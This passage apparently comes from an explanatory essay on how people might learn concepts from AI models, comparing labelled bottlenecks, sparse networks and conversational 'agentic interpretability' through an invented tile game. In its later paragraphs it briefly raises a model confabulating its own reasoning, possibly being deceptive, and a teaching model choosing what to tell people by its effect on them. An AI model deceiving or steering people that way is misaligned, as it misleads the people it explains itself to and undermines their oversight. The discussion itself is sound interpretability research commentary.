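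Suppose such a model learned the invented tile game, in which a tile is valuable if it has more dots than sides, except next to a red tile. No label covers "valuable tile", so the concept would have to go into the unlabelled part or spread across labels such as "counting" and "colour". The labels couldn't explain the concept, but if the unlabelled part contributed most of the score whenever the model judged a tile, investigators would know to look there. They might not notice a concept that was spread across familiar labels. Forcing everything through the labels would keep unfamiliar concepts out of the model, so people couldn't learn about them from it.

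A sparse network is more likely to make the rule readable. It could have a neuron that compares dots with sides and a connection from "red neighbour" that switches that neuron off. Someone who understood the inputs could work out the concept from these connections, even without a word for it. That works for a short rule built from familiar parts. A concept that depended on thousands of small influences would need thousands of connections, and sparse training might make the network learn a cruder version instead. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that more capable models may do complex tasks in ways that have no simple description.

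In 2025 Been Kim and co-authors proposed "agentic interpretability", in which a language model helps people understand it through conversation. The model keeps track of what a person knows and chooses its explanations accordingly. One of their hopes is that people could learn superhuman concepts this way, with tailored help that the grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's puzzles did not have. In the tile game, the model could give more examples of red tiles to a pupil who kept forgetting about them.

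Of these approaches, only teaching aims directly at getting people to acquire the concept. It doesn't require a special architecture, but it takes people's time, and results are hard to compare because each conversation depends on the person as well as the model. The model's explanation may also be a confabulation. Kim and colleagues accept that the method gives a less complete account than inspecting a model's internals, and that it is poorly suited to high-stakes cases where the model may be deceptive. Teaching also adds a component to a plan for non-agentic AI that selects what to tell people based on how it will affect them, which is the incentive Karnofsky's tool was supposed to avoid.

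A pupil who can judge new tiles without the model's help has learned the rule, even if the model's account of its own reasoning is false. For a concept in medicine or physics, people would also have to test its predictions against real-world observations.
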